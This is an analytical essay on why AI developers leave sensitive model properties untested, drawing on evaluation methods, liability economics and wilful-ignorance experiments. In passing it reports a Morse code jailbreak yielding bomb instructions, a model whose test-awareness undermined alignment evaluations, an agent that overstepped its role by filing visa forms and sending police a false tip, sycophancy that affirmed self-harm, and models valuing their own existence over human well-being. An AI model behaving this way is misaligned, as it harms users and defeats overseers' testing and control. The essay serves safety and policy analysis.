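# The cost of declining to measure sensitive properties of AI systems

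## What it means to leave a property of an AI system unmeasured

Companies that build AI systems, and outside bodies that check them, test what a system can do and how it tends to behave. They leave some properties unmeasured because of a law, the threat of a lawsuit, a political dispute or ordinary good manners. In Britain, for example, making a sexual image of a child is a crime even if an AI model generates the image, so a developer who prompted its own model to see whether it would produce one risked prosecution. Lord Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked, or face[d] significant legal risk" when testing for such images, and that developers could not tell when their safeguards failed. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has since given ministers the power to create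 a defence for authorised testers, but nobody is exempt until regulations are made.

The ability to make such images is a sensitive property, meaning a capability or behaviour of an AI system whose measurement is legally risky, embarrassing, politically charged or open to misuse. Declining to measure one may be prudent, but it may also leave a danger, or the real cause of a known harm, undiscovered.

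### How testers evaluate a model

To evaluate an AI system, a tester chooses a property and designs tasks to measure it. Most often the tester writes a fixed set of questions, runs the model on them, marks the answers and reports a percentage. A standard set of such questions is called a benchmark. In red-teaming, people or programs give the model prompts meant to provoke a bad answer. An uplift study compares how well two groups do a task, one with the model's help and one without. The developer usually reports its tests and their results in a document called a system card, and may compare the results with a threshold above which it adds safeguards or withholds the model.

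Small choices in this procedure can change the outcome. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda shaped with input from more than 100 conference participants, recommends that evaluators record the system's version, its surroundings, the task, the elicitation procedure, the success criterion and the assumptions connecting the observed behaviour to a risk.

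Testers also need to separate a model's capabilities, which are what it can do under favourable conditions, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do under ordinary conditions. A woman who learned French at school may be able to order dinner in Paris from a patient waiter, but never speak French at a table where everyone also speaks English. Elicitation is the prompting, tools or further training that a tester uses to bring out a capability or behaviour in order to measure it. An oral examiner can elicit the woman's French by speaking only French, allowing plenty of time and providing a dictionary. If she only shrugs when someone at a noisy party asks her to say something in French, that is poor evidence that she speaks none.

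Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, give the distinction a stricter form. They treat capabilities and propensities as dispositions, like the fragility of a wine glass. The glass is fragile while it stands safely on the shelf, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. To measure a disposition, a tester holds the system fixed, varies the circumstances and tracks the probability of the behaviour:

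p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour, π represents the features of the situation, and θ represents the system's hidden properties. For a capability, the relevant features are those that make the task harder, such as the number of digits in a sum. For a propensity, they are those that make the behaviour more or less inviting, such as a user who seems vulnerable or a hint that nobody is watching.

The formula helps interpret a refusal. If a model declines to describe a chemical synthesis, the tester learns how it responds to one set of incentives, but very little about how difficult a synthesis it could describe.

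### Five ways a property goes unmeasured

Sometimes a property goes unmeasured because nobody thought to test for it. A test plan covers the harms that its writers thought of, and according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people could misuse their systems. In *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) mention a model that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. This was discovered only after release, presumably because nobody had thought to try Morse code earlier.

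A property can also go unmeasured when a test is run but is too weak. Under-elicitation is testing so weakly that the score falls well short of what the model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, brings together two findings on this. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour, observed that models that fail when given a bare question and no tools often succeed with better elicitation. METR, another independent evaluator, found that on certain multi-step tasks the elicitation made far more difference than the version of the model. A low score on a sensitive property may therefore reflect the tester's effort more than the model's limits. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what potential misusers could manage, as the Future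 of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out. Even then, the model may be capable of worse behaviour than the tester finds.

Other results get lost because nobody records them. A tester checking a model's medical knowledge may notice that it lectures some patients and not others, but have nowhere to record this. Averages lose information on a larger scale. Voudouris and colleagues object that a single accuracy figure hides why a model fails, and the same objection applies to bias. A model that serves one group well and another badly can have the same average as a model that serves everyone moderately well. If the tester did not record who was asking, no later analysis can tell the two models apart.

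A developer may also measure a property but not publish the result. Ziosi and colleagues describe the adoption of system cards and similar documents as uneven. Developers can have a good reason to withhold a result, such as an information hazard, which is a risk that arises because true information becomes known or spreads. Song and colleagues point out that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. But an outsider cannot tell whether a developer withheld a result to protect the public, withheld it to protect itself, or never ran the test.

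The fifth way is to train the model not to show the sign a tester would look for. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but may leave the underlying ability intact, so some evaluators ask to test a "helpful-only" version, a copy of the model without the refusals. Similarly, if a developer has trained a model to deny having any experience, the denial is evidence about the training and little else.

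A model can also hide signs of a property without being trained to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that when Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of alignment.

### The sensitive properties and the pressures against testing them

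For each of the main sensitive properties, the table lists a question a tester would want to answer and the pressures the tester is likely to face.

| Sensitive property | What a tester would want to know | Likely discouragement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous knowledge | Can the model help someone to make a pathogen or attack a computer network? | Fear of misuse, terms of use |
| Sexual content | Can it make abuse images, or undress a real person in a photograph? | Criminal law |
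| Manipulation | Can it talk people into things against their own interests? | Liability, fear of misuse |
| Bias between groups | Does it value or treat people differently by race, sex or nationality? | Politics, liability, manners |
| Political slant | Does it favour one party's positions? | Politics |
| Effects on distressed users | Do people in a crisis get better or worse after long conversations with it? | Liability, manners |
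| Self-reports of experience | What does it say about its own inner life, and does the answer hold steady? | Manners |

These pressures discourage measurement in different ways. Criminal law can punish the act of testing itself. Liability gives companies a motive for strategic ignorance, the choice not to learn something because knowing would bring burdens or duties. For example, a company that has measured how its chatbot affects suicidal users holds a document that could turn up in court. Terms of use, the contract under which outsiders get access to a model, can forbid the probing that a test requires. Measuring political bias invites objections whether a model is found to lean left, lean right or be neutral. Social norms discourage researchers from asking questions that colleagues would find tasteless or silly. Fear of misuse is the worry that a test would create or advertise the danger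 it is meant to detect, and it is sometimes justified.

### Telling a taboo from oversight, cost and lack of method

A measurement taboo is a law, rule, incentive or custom that discourages people from measuring something, whatever the result would be. But many gaps in AI testing have more ordinary explanations.

One reason a property of an AI system goes unmeasured is that measuring it is expensive. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single run of Stanford's HELM benchmarks on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours on high-end processors for the open ones. The paper also cites a count in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 considered how people and the system interact. Marking text answers is much cheaper than following people for months,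 so this figure alone doesn't show that developers were avoiding awkward questions about their users.

Other gaps exist because researchers lack a reliable method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some faults may appear only in real use, so no test before release would catch them. Tests of a model's values have a related problem. Song and colleagues cite work showing that the results can vary greatly with simple features of the experiment. They also cite work in which widely used systems placed more value on their own existence than on human well-being, a result that a developer would find embarrassing. A researcher who doesn't measure a model's values may be squeamish about the answer or may just doubt the tests.

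Discouragement stopped a test if the test would have gone ahead without it and with everything else unchanged. One way to check is to look for a similar property that is as costly and as hard to measure but carries no stigma. Suppose a developer follows students for a month to see how well its chatbot teaches them, but never follows lonely users for a month to see how the chatbot affects them. Cost and method would then be poor explanations for the difference, although the developer might simply not have thought of the second study.

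A taboo on testing a property directly can also create a new problem of method, because testers must then infer the answer from the tests still allowed. Voudouris and colleagues suggest measuring a model on harmless tasks that share the structure of the dangerous one and extrapolating, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without testing it to catastrophic failure. They acknowledge that the main scientific challenge is describing both kinds of task in shared terms.

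Some of these cases fit a scheme by the historian Robert Proctor, which Kourany and Carrier (2020) describe in *Science and the Production of Ignorance*. Proctor distinguishes ignorance that somebody creates as a ploy, ignorance that is an unintended by-product of research choices, and "virtuous" ignorance, which researchers accept for the sake of some value. The ban on making abuse images is an example of virtuous ignorance, at least in its purpose, while the Morse code case is a by-product of research choices.

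### Undone science

In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use the title phrase for research that goes unfunded, unfinished or ignored although social movements or other civic groups consider it worth doing. They also borrow the sociologist Matthias Gross's distinction between "nonknowledge", a known gap that people think worth filling, and "negative knowledge", which people consider dangerous or not worth pursuing. The same gap can be both, because different groups may judge it differently. A parents' group may regard the effect of chatbots on distressed teenagers as an urgent question, while a company's lawyers would prefer that nobody on the staff studied it.

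One of the four studies that Frickel and colleagues bring together is about taboos. Joanna Kempner and her team interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about work that they or their colleagues had avoided. Formal rules explained some of the avoidance, but more often the researchers had run into an unwritten limit, which they knew about because someone had rebuked them or a colleague for crossing it. Some alcoholism researchers wanted to run trials that teach alcoholics to drink moderately, but held back because many Americans consider any goal short of abstinence unacceptable. Kempner's team chose its fields to show the range of such experiences, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common they are.

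The idea of undone science should be applied to AI with some care, because it assumes that the missing research would do good. Frickel and colleagues themselves note that most people want some research to stay undone, such as the experiments on human beings that the Nuremberg Code restricts. They also describe "undoable" science. Campaigners against chlorine chemistry argued that regulators could never finish testing thousands of chlorinated compounds one at a time, and that each call for more tests helped sustain a system that was bound to fail. A call for one more AI benchmark could have the same effect if no benchmark can measure the property in question.

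### What would count as a cost

A gap in testing is not in itself a cost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, points out that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists. A measurement taboo has a cost only if people lose something through not knowing. The loss can take three forms.

Developers who leave a property of an AI system unmeasured may see a harm but miss its cause. According to Song and colleagues, researchers who examined the web-scale datasets on which developers commonly train models found abusive and even illegal material. Had nobody looked, developers might have gone on filtering bad outputs without cleaning the data.

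Developers who leave a property unmeasured may miss a risk and have no warning before it causes harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an analysis of posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, which found that talk of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. A developer who was counting such posts at the time could have had most of those six months to respond.

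When nobody has measured a property of an AI system, people may blame the wrong thing for a harm. If a man becomes delusional during weeks of conversation with a chatbot, his family might blame the chatbot while the company blames his illness. Without data on how comparable people fared, nobody can show who is right, and the company may retrain a harmless model or leave a harmful one unchanged.

Each of these losses has to be compared with what would have happened if someone had measured. A harm that followed a gap in testing can be blamed on that gap only if the methods of the time could have found the problem and someone would have acted on the result. OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o, but in April 2025 those evaluations reportedly missed a degree of flattery that led the model to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Catching that problem would have required better tests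 as well as the freedom to run them.

Measuring a sensitive property can also do harm, which should be weighed against the harm of leaving it unmeasured. Testers may have to create illegal images to count them, a method for eliciting a weapon design may leak, and newspapers may quote an unreliable bias score as fact. A taboo against a test does some good if the test would have found a danger that nobody was going to act on and given strangers dangerous instructions in the process.

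## Why a developer might gain from not knowing

Someone who can learn a fact for free before making a decision should never expect to do worse by learning it. The British statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. His proof assumes that learning the fact changes only what the decision-maker believes. But an AI developer that learns of a danger may also face larger damages in court or lose customers, so it can gain by leaving a model untested.

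### Good's theorem

Good wanted to explain why a rational person should collect more evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points out that Frank Ramsey had already reached Good's result in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson anticipated the argument in 1931.

The theorem is about the value of information, which is how much a decision-maker's expected result improves by learning something before choosing. Suppose a woman must choose one act a from a fixed list. The world may be in any of several states s, and u(a, s) is how much she values the outcome. If she chooses at once, she picks the act that does best on average:

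V₀ = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

If she first makes an observation with possible results e, she can pick a different act for each result:

V₁ = Σₑ p(e) maxₐ Σₛ p(s | e) u(a, s)

V₁ is never smaller than V₀. If she made the observation, ignored it and did what she would have done anyway, she would get V₀ on average. If she instead picks the best act for each result, she expects to do at least as well whatever the result, and strictly better overall if some possible result would give her good reason to change her mind.

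The proof assumes that she chooses by expected value, updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule and has stable preferences. It also assumes that the observation uses none of her time or other resources, causes her no distress, and doesn't change which acts are open to her or how well they would turn out. This last assumption fails for a woman who wonders whether her husband is faithful if hiring a detective might itself end the marriage.

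Wheeler calls it Bayesian "lore" that every apparent exception to Good's result involves a hidden cost of learning. For developers, that cost is often legal, since a developer can pay more for the same release if it knew about the danger beforehand.

### A model that may be dangerous

Suppose a new model is dangerous with probability 0.1. The developer can release it without guards, release it with guards such as filters and identity checks, or hold it back. An unguarded release earns 10 and a guarded release earns 6. If the model is dangerous, the unguarded release does 100 of damage and the guarded release does 10.

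| Choice | Result if safe | Result if dangerous | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain release | 10 | −90 | 0 |
| Guarded release | 6 | −4 | 5 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer bears every loss, its best choice without a test is the guarded release, worth 5. A perfect test would let it release a safe model without safeguards and hold back a dangerous one, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The developer should therefore be willing to pay up to 4 for that test.

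Real tests make mistakes, but they can still be useful. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of safe ones (its specificity). It flags the model with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125. A flagged model is dangerous with probability 0.64, so the developer holds it back. A cleared model is dangerous with probability of about 0.023, so the developer releases it plainly. Overall, the developer earns 10 with probability 0.875 and loses 100 with probability 0.02, for an expected result of 8.75 − 2 = 6.75, which is 1.75 more than without the test.

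Nobody could assign a figure like 0.1 to a real model with much confidence. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report that there is no consensus on how best to model such risks, and that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative. The example can show the direction of an incentive, but not its strength for any actual company.

### When other people bear most of the losses

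Suppose the developer pays for only a tenth of the damage and the public bears the rest. But if the developer knew the model was dangerous, a court will make it pay for all the damage.

Without a test, the developer expects 9 from a plain release, after subtracting 1 in expected damages. A guarded release would be worth only 5.9, so it chooses the plain one. With a perfect test, it still earns 10 if the model is safe. If the model is dangerous, the developer now knows and would have to pay in full, so it holds the model back and earns nothing. It therefore still expects 9 before paying for the test, and any testing cost is enough to deter it from testing. The test would have raised society's result, meaning the developer's earnings minus everyone's losses, from 0 to 9.

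The incentive to test weakens mostly because the public bears the losses. If the developer bore a tenth of the losses whether or not it knew of the danger, a perfect test would raise its expected result from 9 to 9.5, because the developer would put guards on a dangerous model. Moving losses onto the public therefore cuts the value of the test from 4 to 0.5, and the penalty for knowing removes the remaining 0.5.

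An imperfect test is even less attractive to the developer. If a court would treat a flag as knowledge, the developer has to hold back every flagged model, although 36% of them are safe. Its expected result falls from 9 to 8.55, so it would refuse the test even if the test were free. Society's result would still rise from 0 to 6.75. Tests of a model's values are similarly unreliable, so a developer can have both an honest scientific objection to them and a financial motive to object.

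A company can be penalized for what it knows even without a formal rule. For example, lawyers suing Meta over harm to young users have used the company's own research against it. The motive to avoid knowing is not limited to companies. In laboratory experiments, people often decline free information that would make a selfish choice uncomfortable.

### Why forced disclosure can reduce testing

A regulator might respond by requiring developers to publish whatever they find. Economists have studied this remedy since the 1980s, mostly for consumer products, and it can backfire.

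In their 1984 working paper *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite consider a seller who can test its product for free without buyers knowing whether it has. If the seller can keep quiet about the result, buyers assume that a silent seller tested and disliked what it found, because a seller that can hide a bad result loses nothing by testing. That suspicion pushes sellers to test and publish. If the law requires the seller to publish any result it has, silence becomes good evidence that it never tested. Buyers then treat the product as average, and the seller may prefer that to testing.

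In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) assume that testing is costly and that the cost differs from firm to firm. Some firms that disclose nothing are therefore ignorant of their products' risks, which makes it easier for other firms to hide bad news by staying silent.

A simplified version of their argument assumes that prices are fixed and one product in ten is dangerous. A firm earns 10 if buyers are sure its product is safe, 0 if they are sure it is dangerous, and a proportionate amount in between. If firms must disclose their test results, buyers can infer that a silent firm has not tested, so it earns 9. A firm that tests earns 10 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing, which also averages 9, so no test is worth paying for.

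If firms may hide bad results, buyers distrust firms that report none. Suppose so many firms have tested that a fifth of the silent firms' products are dangerous. A silent firm then earns 8, while a firm that tests expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8. The test is now worth 1.8 to the firm, partly because it can hide a bad result and partly because buyers pay less when it has no result to show.

In the full model, firms can adjust their prices to what they learn, so a test still has some value to them under forced disclosure, but always less than under voluntary disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell show that either system can be better for society. Under forced disclosure buyers learn everything that firms know, while under voluntary disclosure firms learn more but can reveal only the good news. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple rule for when one effect outweighs the other.

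Their model may understate the case for voluntary disclosure in AI, because firms in it can't repair a product after a bad test result. An AI developer often can, by retraining the AI system or adding filters, so a test may protect users even if nobody outside the company hears about it. But outsiders can't check a repair they don't know about.

Stricter enforcement of disclosure rules doesn't remove the incentive to avoid knowing. In *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018) modelled a firm that risks a fine for hiding what it knows. Tougher enforcement made the firm report less selectively, but also made it look for less information.

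A White House order from October 2026 could give AI developers a reason not to look for incidents involving their own systems. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reported that one of Anthropic's internal AI agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The company apparently discovered this only while searching old logs of its agents' activity. The White House then ordered Anthropic and other leading developers to disclose any known incidents of this kind immediately. A developer that never searched its logs would have nothing to disclose. Requiring developers to search their logs as well would close that gap, but the government would then have to decide how thorough the search must be.

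### Ignorance as self-discipline

Good's theorem also assumes that the person who learns the fact will later act on it as she would now want to. Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti dropped this assumption in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000), which models a person who gives too much weight to the present and so can't trust herself to use good news well.

Suppose a man may be tempted to smoke tomorrow. The pleasure is worth 1, and the later harm is either 1.2 or 4, with equal probability. Today he thinks smoking is a bad idea in both cases, but tomorrow he will count the later harm at only half its size. If he still doesn't know which harm he faces, he will compare 1 with half the average harm of 2.6, which is 1.3, and abstain. If he has learned that the harm is only 1.2, he will compare 1 with 0.6 and smoke. By today's judgment, he can therefore be right to refuse a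 free medical report that would tell him which harm he faces.

Something similar could happen inside a company. A safety board may suspect that colleagues facing a launch date would use a mildly reassuring result to remove safeguards the board thinks are worth keeping. Not testing would then make the release more cautious, whereas the developer in the earlier example avoided testing in order to release without such safeguards. The argument for not testing is weaker if the board can commit the company beforehand to a response to each possible result, because the board can then learn the result without giving anyone an excuse to remove the safeguards.

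### Making ignorance expensive

Lawmakers can influence a developer that avoids testing to save money by changing who pays. The table shows the earlier example under four liability rules, assuming a perfect test.

| What the developer pays | Its result untested | Its result with the test | What the test is worth to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tenth, or everything if it knew | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| A tenth, whether or not it knew | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
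| Everything if it knew or failed to test, otherwise a tenth | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Everything, in all cases | 5 | 9 | 4 |

Under negligence law, people pay for an accident only if they took less care than they should have. Whether this rewards ignorance depends on how courts define care. If a judge asks what a careful developer would have done with the facts this developer had, ignorance is an excuse. If the judge asks what a careful developer would have tried to find out, failing to test is itself negligent, as in the third row.

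The standard analysis is Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). As Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarise it in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), Shavell compared several versions of negligence with strict liability, under which whoever causes a harm pays for it however careful they were. Strict liability led people to learn as much about their risks as was best for society, while the outcome under negligence depended on the details of the rule.

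Punishing failure to test can also lead developers to test too much. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite an argument by Louis Kaplow and Shavell that negligence gives people too strong a reason to seek information, because anyone who meets the standard of care escapes liability. In the earlier example, under the rule in the third row, running the imperfect test raises the developer's expected result from 5 to 8.55, a gain of 3.55. Society gains only 1.75, so the developer might buy a test that costs more than it is worth to society.

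A sham test would be far worse for society. If a court accepted a test that clears every model, the developer could run it and release plainly, raising its own result from 5 to 9 while society's fell from 5 to 0. A court that punishes failure to test therefore has to judge how thoroughly the developer tested. For AI, that means judging elicitation, on which experts disagree.

Lawmakers could instead require particular tests. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control what firms find out, forcing them to disclose it would do no harm. But regulators rarely know enough to specify the tests well. Under the American rules that Polinsky and Shavell cite, bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but don't have to check whether the smoke is toxic.

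A developer allowed to design the required test itself has little reason to make the test sensitive. The developer in the earlier example pays a tenth of the damage unless it knew the model was dangerous. If the test gives no false alarms, the developer ends up with 9 whether the test catches every dangerous model or only half of them. Society gets 9 with the better test and 4.5 with the worse one. In a related model, *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that sellers who choose their own tests tend towards simple pass/fail certificates, and that a planner could improve outcomes by raising the standard for certification.

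Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, wants the government or neutral outside experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate their models' risks properly. In September 2026, American senators were discussing a looser arrangement, in which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). This would encourage testing only if the secretary rejected weak tests as proof.

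### The debate over strict liability in 2026

Negligence is the usual rule for accidents, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities (Shavell, 2008, *Liability for accidents*). In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that building the most advanced AI is one of these activities, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger.

By autumn 2026 the idea had reached legislators. In July the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, drafted a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable. Victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering their injury, and the bill would bar developers from using contracts to make others cover their losses. On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents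 liable, in civil and criminal law, for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley's call for new AI rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The European Commission had withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) described renewed calls for legislation.

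Advocates mostly argue that strict liability would make developers more careful, but it should also make them more curious. A developer that pays for all the damage in any case gains no legal advantage from ignorance. With the imperfect test, its gain is 1.75, exactly the same as society's. Polinsky and Shavell add that under strict liability it makes no difference whether disclosure is forced or voluntary, since buyers who expect full compensation needn't worry about the risk. (They allow that this changes if buyers can take precautions of their own.)

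These results assume that the developer can pay in full. If it can pay at most 20, a perfect test is worth only 1 to it instead of 4. If it can pay at most 5, the test is worth nothing, because the developer would release the model plainly even if it knew of the danger. The Future of Life Institute's ban on shifting losses by contract doesn't help, since the largest harms from AI could exceed any company's assets.

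Insurance can also weaken the incentive to test. A risk-averse developer that hasn't tested its system can buy cover at a price that averages the safe and dangerous cases. If it tests, it may learn that its system is dangerous and face much higher costs. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that this risk can leave the developer better off not knowing, even if testing is free, under both strict liability and negligence.

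For many sensitive properties, the biggest difficulty is proof. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they must still show that the product caused their injury. Investigators may be able to trace a hacked network to an AI agent, but it is much harder to show that a chatbot deepened one teenager's depression, or that a model treated one job applicant slightly worse because of her nationality. The evidence may be what the developer chose not to collect. If victims can trace only one harm in ten, the developer again pays for only a tenth of the damage. If its own test results would help them trace the rest, it again has a reason not to test.

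*The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, from the American think tank AEI, argues that courts should apply existing law consistently to people and machines and not treat AI as inherently suspect. Kahn mentions worries that strict liability might not work, might curtail open-source development and might push AI companies to compete with their own customers. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, rejects a special exemption for open-source developers, arguing that tort law doesn't let charitable actors do harm with impunity. But Choi defends a duty of due care, which is less demanding than strict liability.

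Others support liability but think it insufficient. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, complains that some on the libertarian right endorse liability and then use it as an argument against regulation. The incentives for testing partly support his view. When harms are too large to pay for or too diffuse to trace, the threat of a lawsuit gives a developer little reason to look for them beforehand, so a testing requirement would still be useful.

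Jahangir notes that the European debate also covers who is responsible for accidents during testing, before a product is on sale. If developers are strictly liable for those accidents, they have good reason to test safely, but risky tests become more expensive. A law that exempted test accidents would make risky tests cheaper but give developers less reason to test safely.

In *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution*, the law professor David Dana made a case for reducing liability, using the example of nanotechnology, where manufacturers also knew little about the hazards of their products. The second row of the table shows how this could help. If the law stopped penalising the developer for what it knew, the developer would run any perfect test that cost less than 0.5, and society's result would rise from 0 to 8.6 before subtracting the cost of the test. The developer would then release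 a dangerous model with guards instead of holding it back, and the public would still bear nine-tenths of the damage.

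## Experiments on people and models that can choose not to know

Developers can have a financial reason to leave a model untested, because courts may punish them for what they knew. But people also turn down free information when no court is involved and nobody else will find out what they knew. Economists have studied this mostly with one simple game played for a few dollars. In 2026, a researcher at the University of Michigan gave four AI models a similar choice about whether to read a safety report.

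### A game with a hidden payoff

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang paired people anonymously and let one member of each pair choose between two payments. Option A always gave the chooser $6 and option B always $5. What each option paid the partner depended on which of two versions of the game the pair was playing.

| | Chooser gets | Partner gets if interests conflict | Partner gets if interests agree |
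| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In the baseline, choosers knew that their interests conflicted with their partner's, and 74% picked B, giving up a dollar so that their partner, a stranger, would get four dollars more.

In the other condition, choosers knew only that the two versions were equally likely. They could click a button to find out which one they were playing. Clicking was free, and the partner would never learn whether they had clicked. Even so, 44% decided without looking. When interests conflicted, only 37% picked B, half the baseline rate. Three-quarters of those who had looked picked B, compared with none of those who hadn't.

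A simple wish to be fair can't explain this. Anyone willing to pay a dollar to help a stranger should want to know whether the dollar will help, and by Good's theorem finding out for free can't leave them worse off. Only people who would take the $6 anyway have no use for the answer, and in the baseline just 26% took it.

A more mundane explanation is that clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) removed the extra effort and delay by having choosers open one of two folders, marked as either revealing or not revealing the partner's payoffs. It also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. Still, 53% chose not to know, and the share who chose generously fell from 78% in the baseline to 22%. Only 27 of the 54 students were choosers, so these percentages are rough.

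*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 22 studies of this kind, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. On average, 40% of participants avoided the information. Participants chose generously 55% of the time when experimenters told them the consequences and 39% of the time when they could avoid finding out.

Ignorance rates vary widely around the averages. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports rates from 16% to 73% across 14 of the published articles. In one experiment it describes, ignorance fell sharply when choosers had to state whether they wanted to know, and fell again when the information appeared by default. Putting the two decisions on separate screens cut ignorance substantially in one study and made almost no difference in another. Small changes in wording had large effects in pilot studies. Experiments in Norway did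 not find the usual effect.

### Conscience or carelessness

In *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017), Zachary Grossman and Joël van der Weele argue that people avoid such information to keep a good opinion of themselves. An obvious objection is that people who refuse to look know that they refused, so it isn't clear why an excuse they arranged for themselves should still comfort them.

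Their answer is a model, which Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, set out in an earlier version. A person's satisfaction is

u = a(θW − c) − kI + μE[θ | σ, a]

Here a is 1 if she acts generously and 0 if she doesn't, c is what she gives up by being generous, and W is the good it does, which may be zero. θ is how much she cares about others. I is 1 if she looks, and k is what she gives up by looking. The last term is her self-image. She can't observe θ, so she infers it from what she knew (σ) and what she did, and μ is how much that inference matters to her.

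Suppose giving costs her 10, and there is an 80% chance that giving would do some good, which she would value at 4.5. If she looks and does the right thing, her self-image is worth 5.6 to her. If she looks and knowingly takes the money at her partner's expense, she has to conclude that she is completely selfish, and that self-image is worth 0. If she takes the money without looking, she has behaved like many moderately decent people, and that self-image is worth 1.6.

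If she looks and finds that giving would do good, she gives, because 4.5 + 5.6 − 10 = 0.1 is slightly better than 0. If she finds that it would do no good, she keeps the money and her good self-image, for a payoff of 5.6. Looking is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 5.6 = 1.2 on average. Not looking is worth 1.6, so she doesn't look. She can still truthfully tell herself that she would have given if somebody had told her it would help.

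Grossman and van der Weele tested the idea by changing when people could look. In one condition, choosers first had to commit to an option for each version of the game. The information could no longer affect their choice, yet only 26% stayed ignorant, compared with 54% of people who could look before choosing. Someone who cared only about the payments would have had more reason to look beforehand than afterward. In another experiment, 12% of choosers paid half a euro to stay ignorant, though that was only four people out of 33. When looking was free, 11 people declined. Three of them said they wanted to avoid a bad conscience, and two said they wanted to avoid "having to be nice".

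Vu and colleagues tried to separate self-image from laziness and inattention as reasons for not looking. They compared people who had chosen to look with people whom the experimenters had told, and found that those who had looked were seven percentage points more likely to be generous. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, Linh Vu and Margarita Leib argue that the two groups would have behaved alike if confusion, laziness or indifference were the only cause of ignorance. They accept that some people may have failed to click by accident.

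Their argument works for confusion, but less well for indifference. Someone who will take the $6 regardless gains nothing by clicking. If such people don't click, those who do will be more generous on average, even if nobody is protecting a self-image.

Exley and Kessler (2021) ran a more direct test in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*. They had some people choose between A and B on behalf of two strangers, one of whom received the payment that would normally have gone to the chooser. These choosers couldn't be selfish, so they didn't need ignorance as an excuse. Across four studies with 4,626 participants, between 66% and 81% of the usual information avoidance remained, so self-image could account for at most 34% of it. Some of the rest came from a dislike of trading one person's interests against another's or of hearing bad news, and some from laziness, inattention and confusion.

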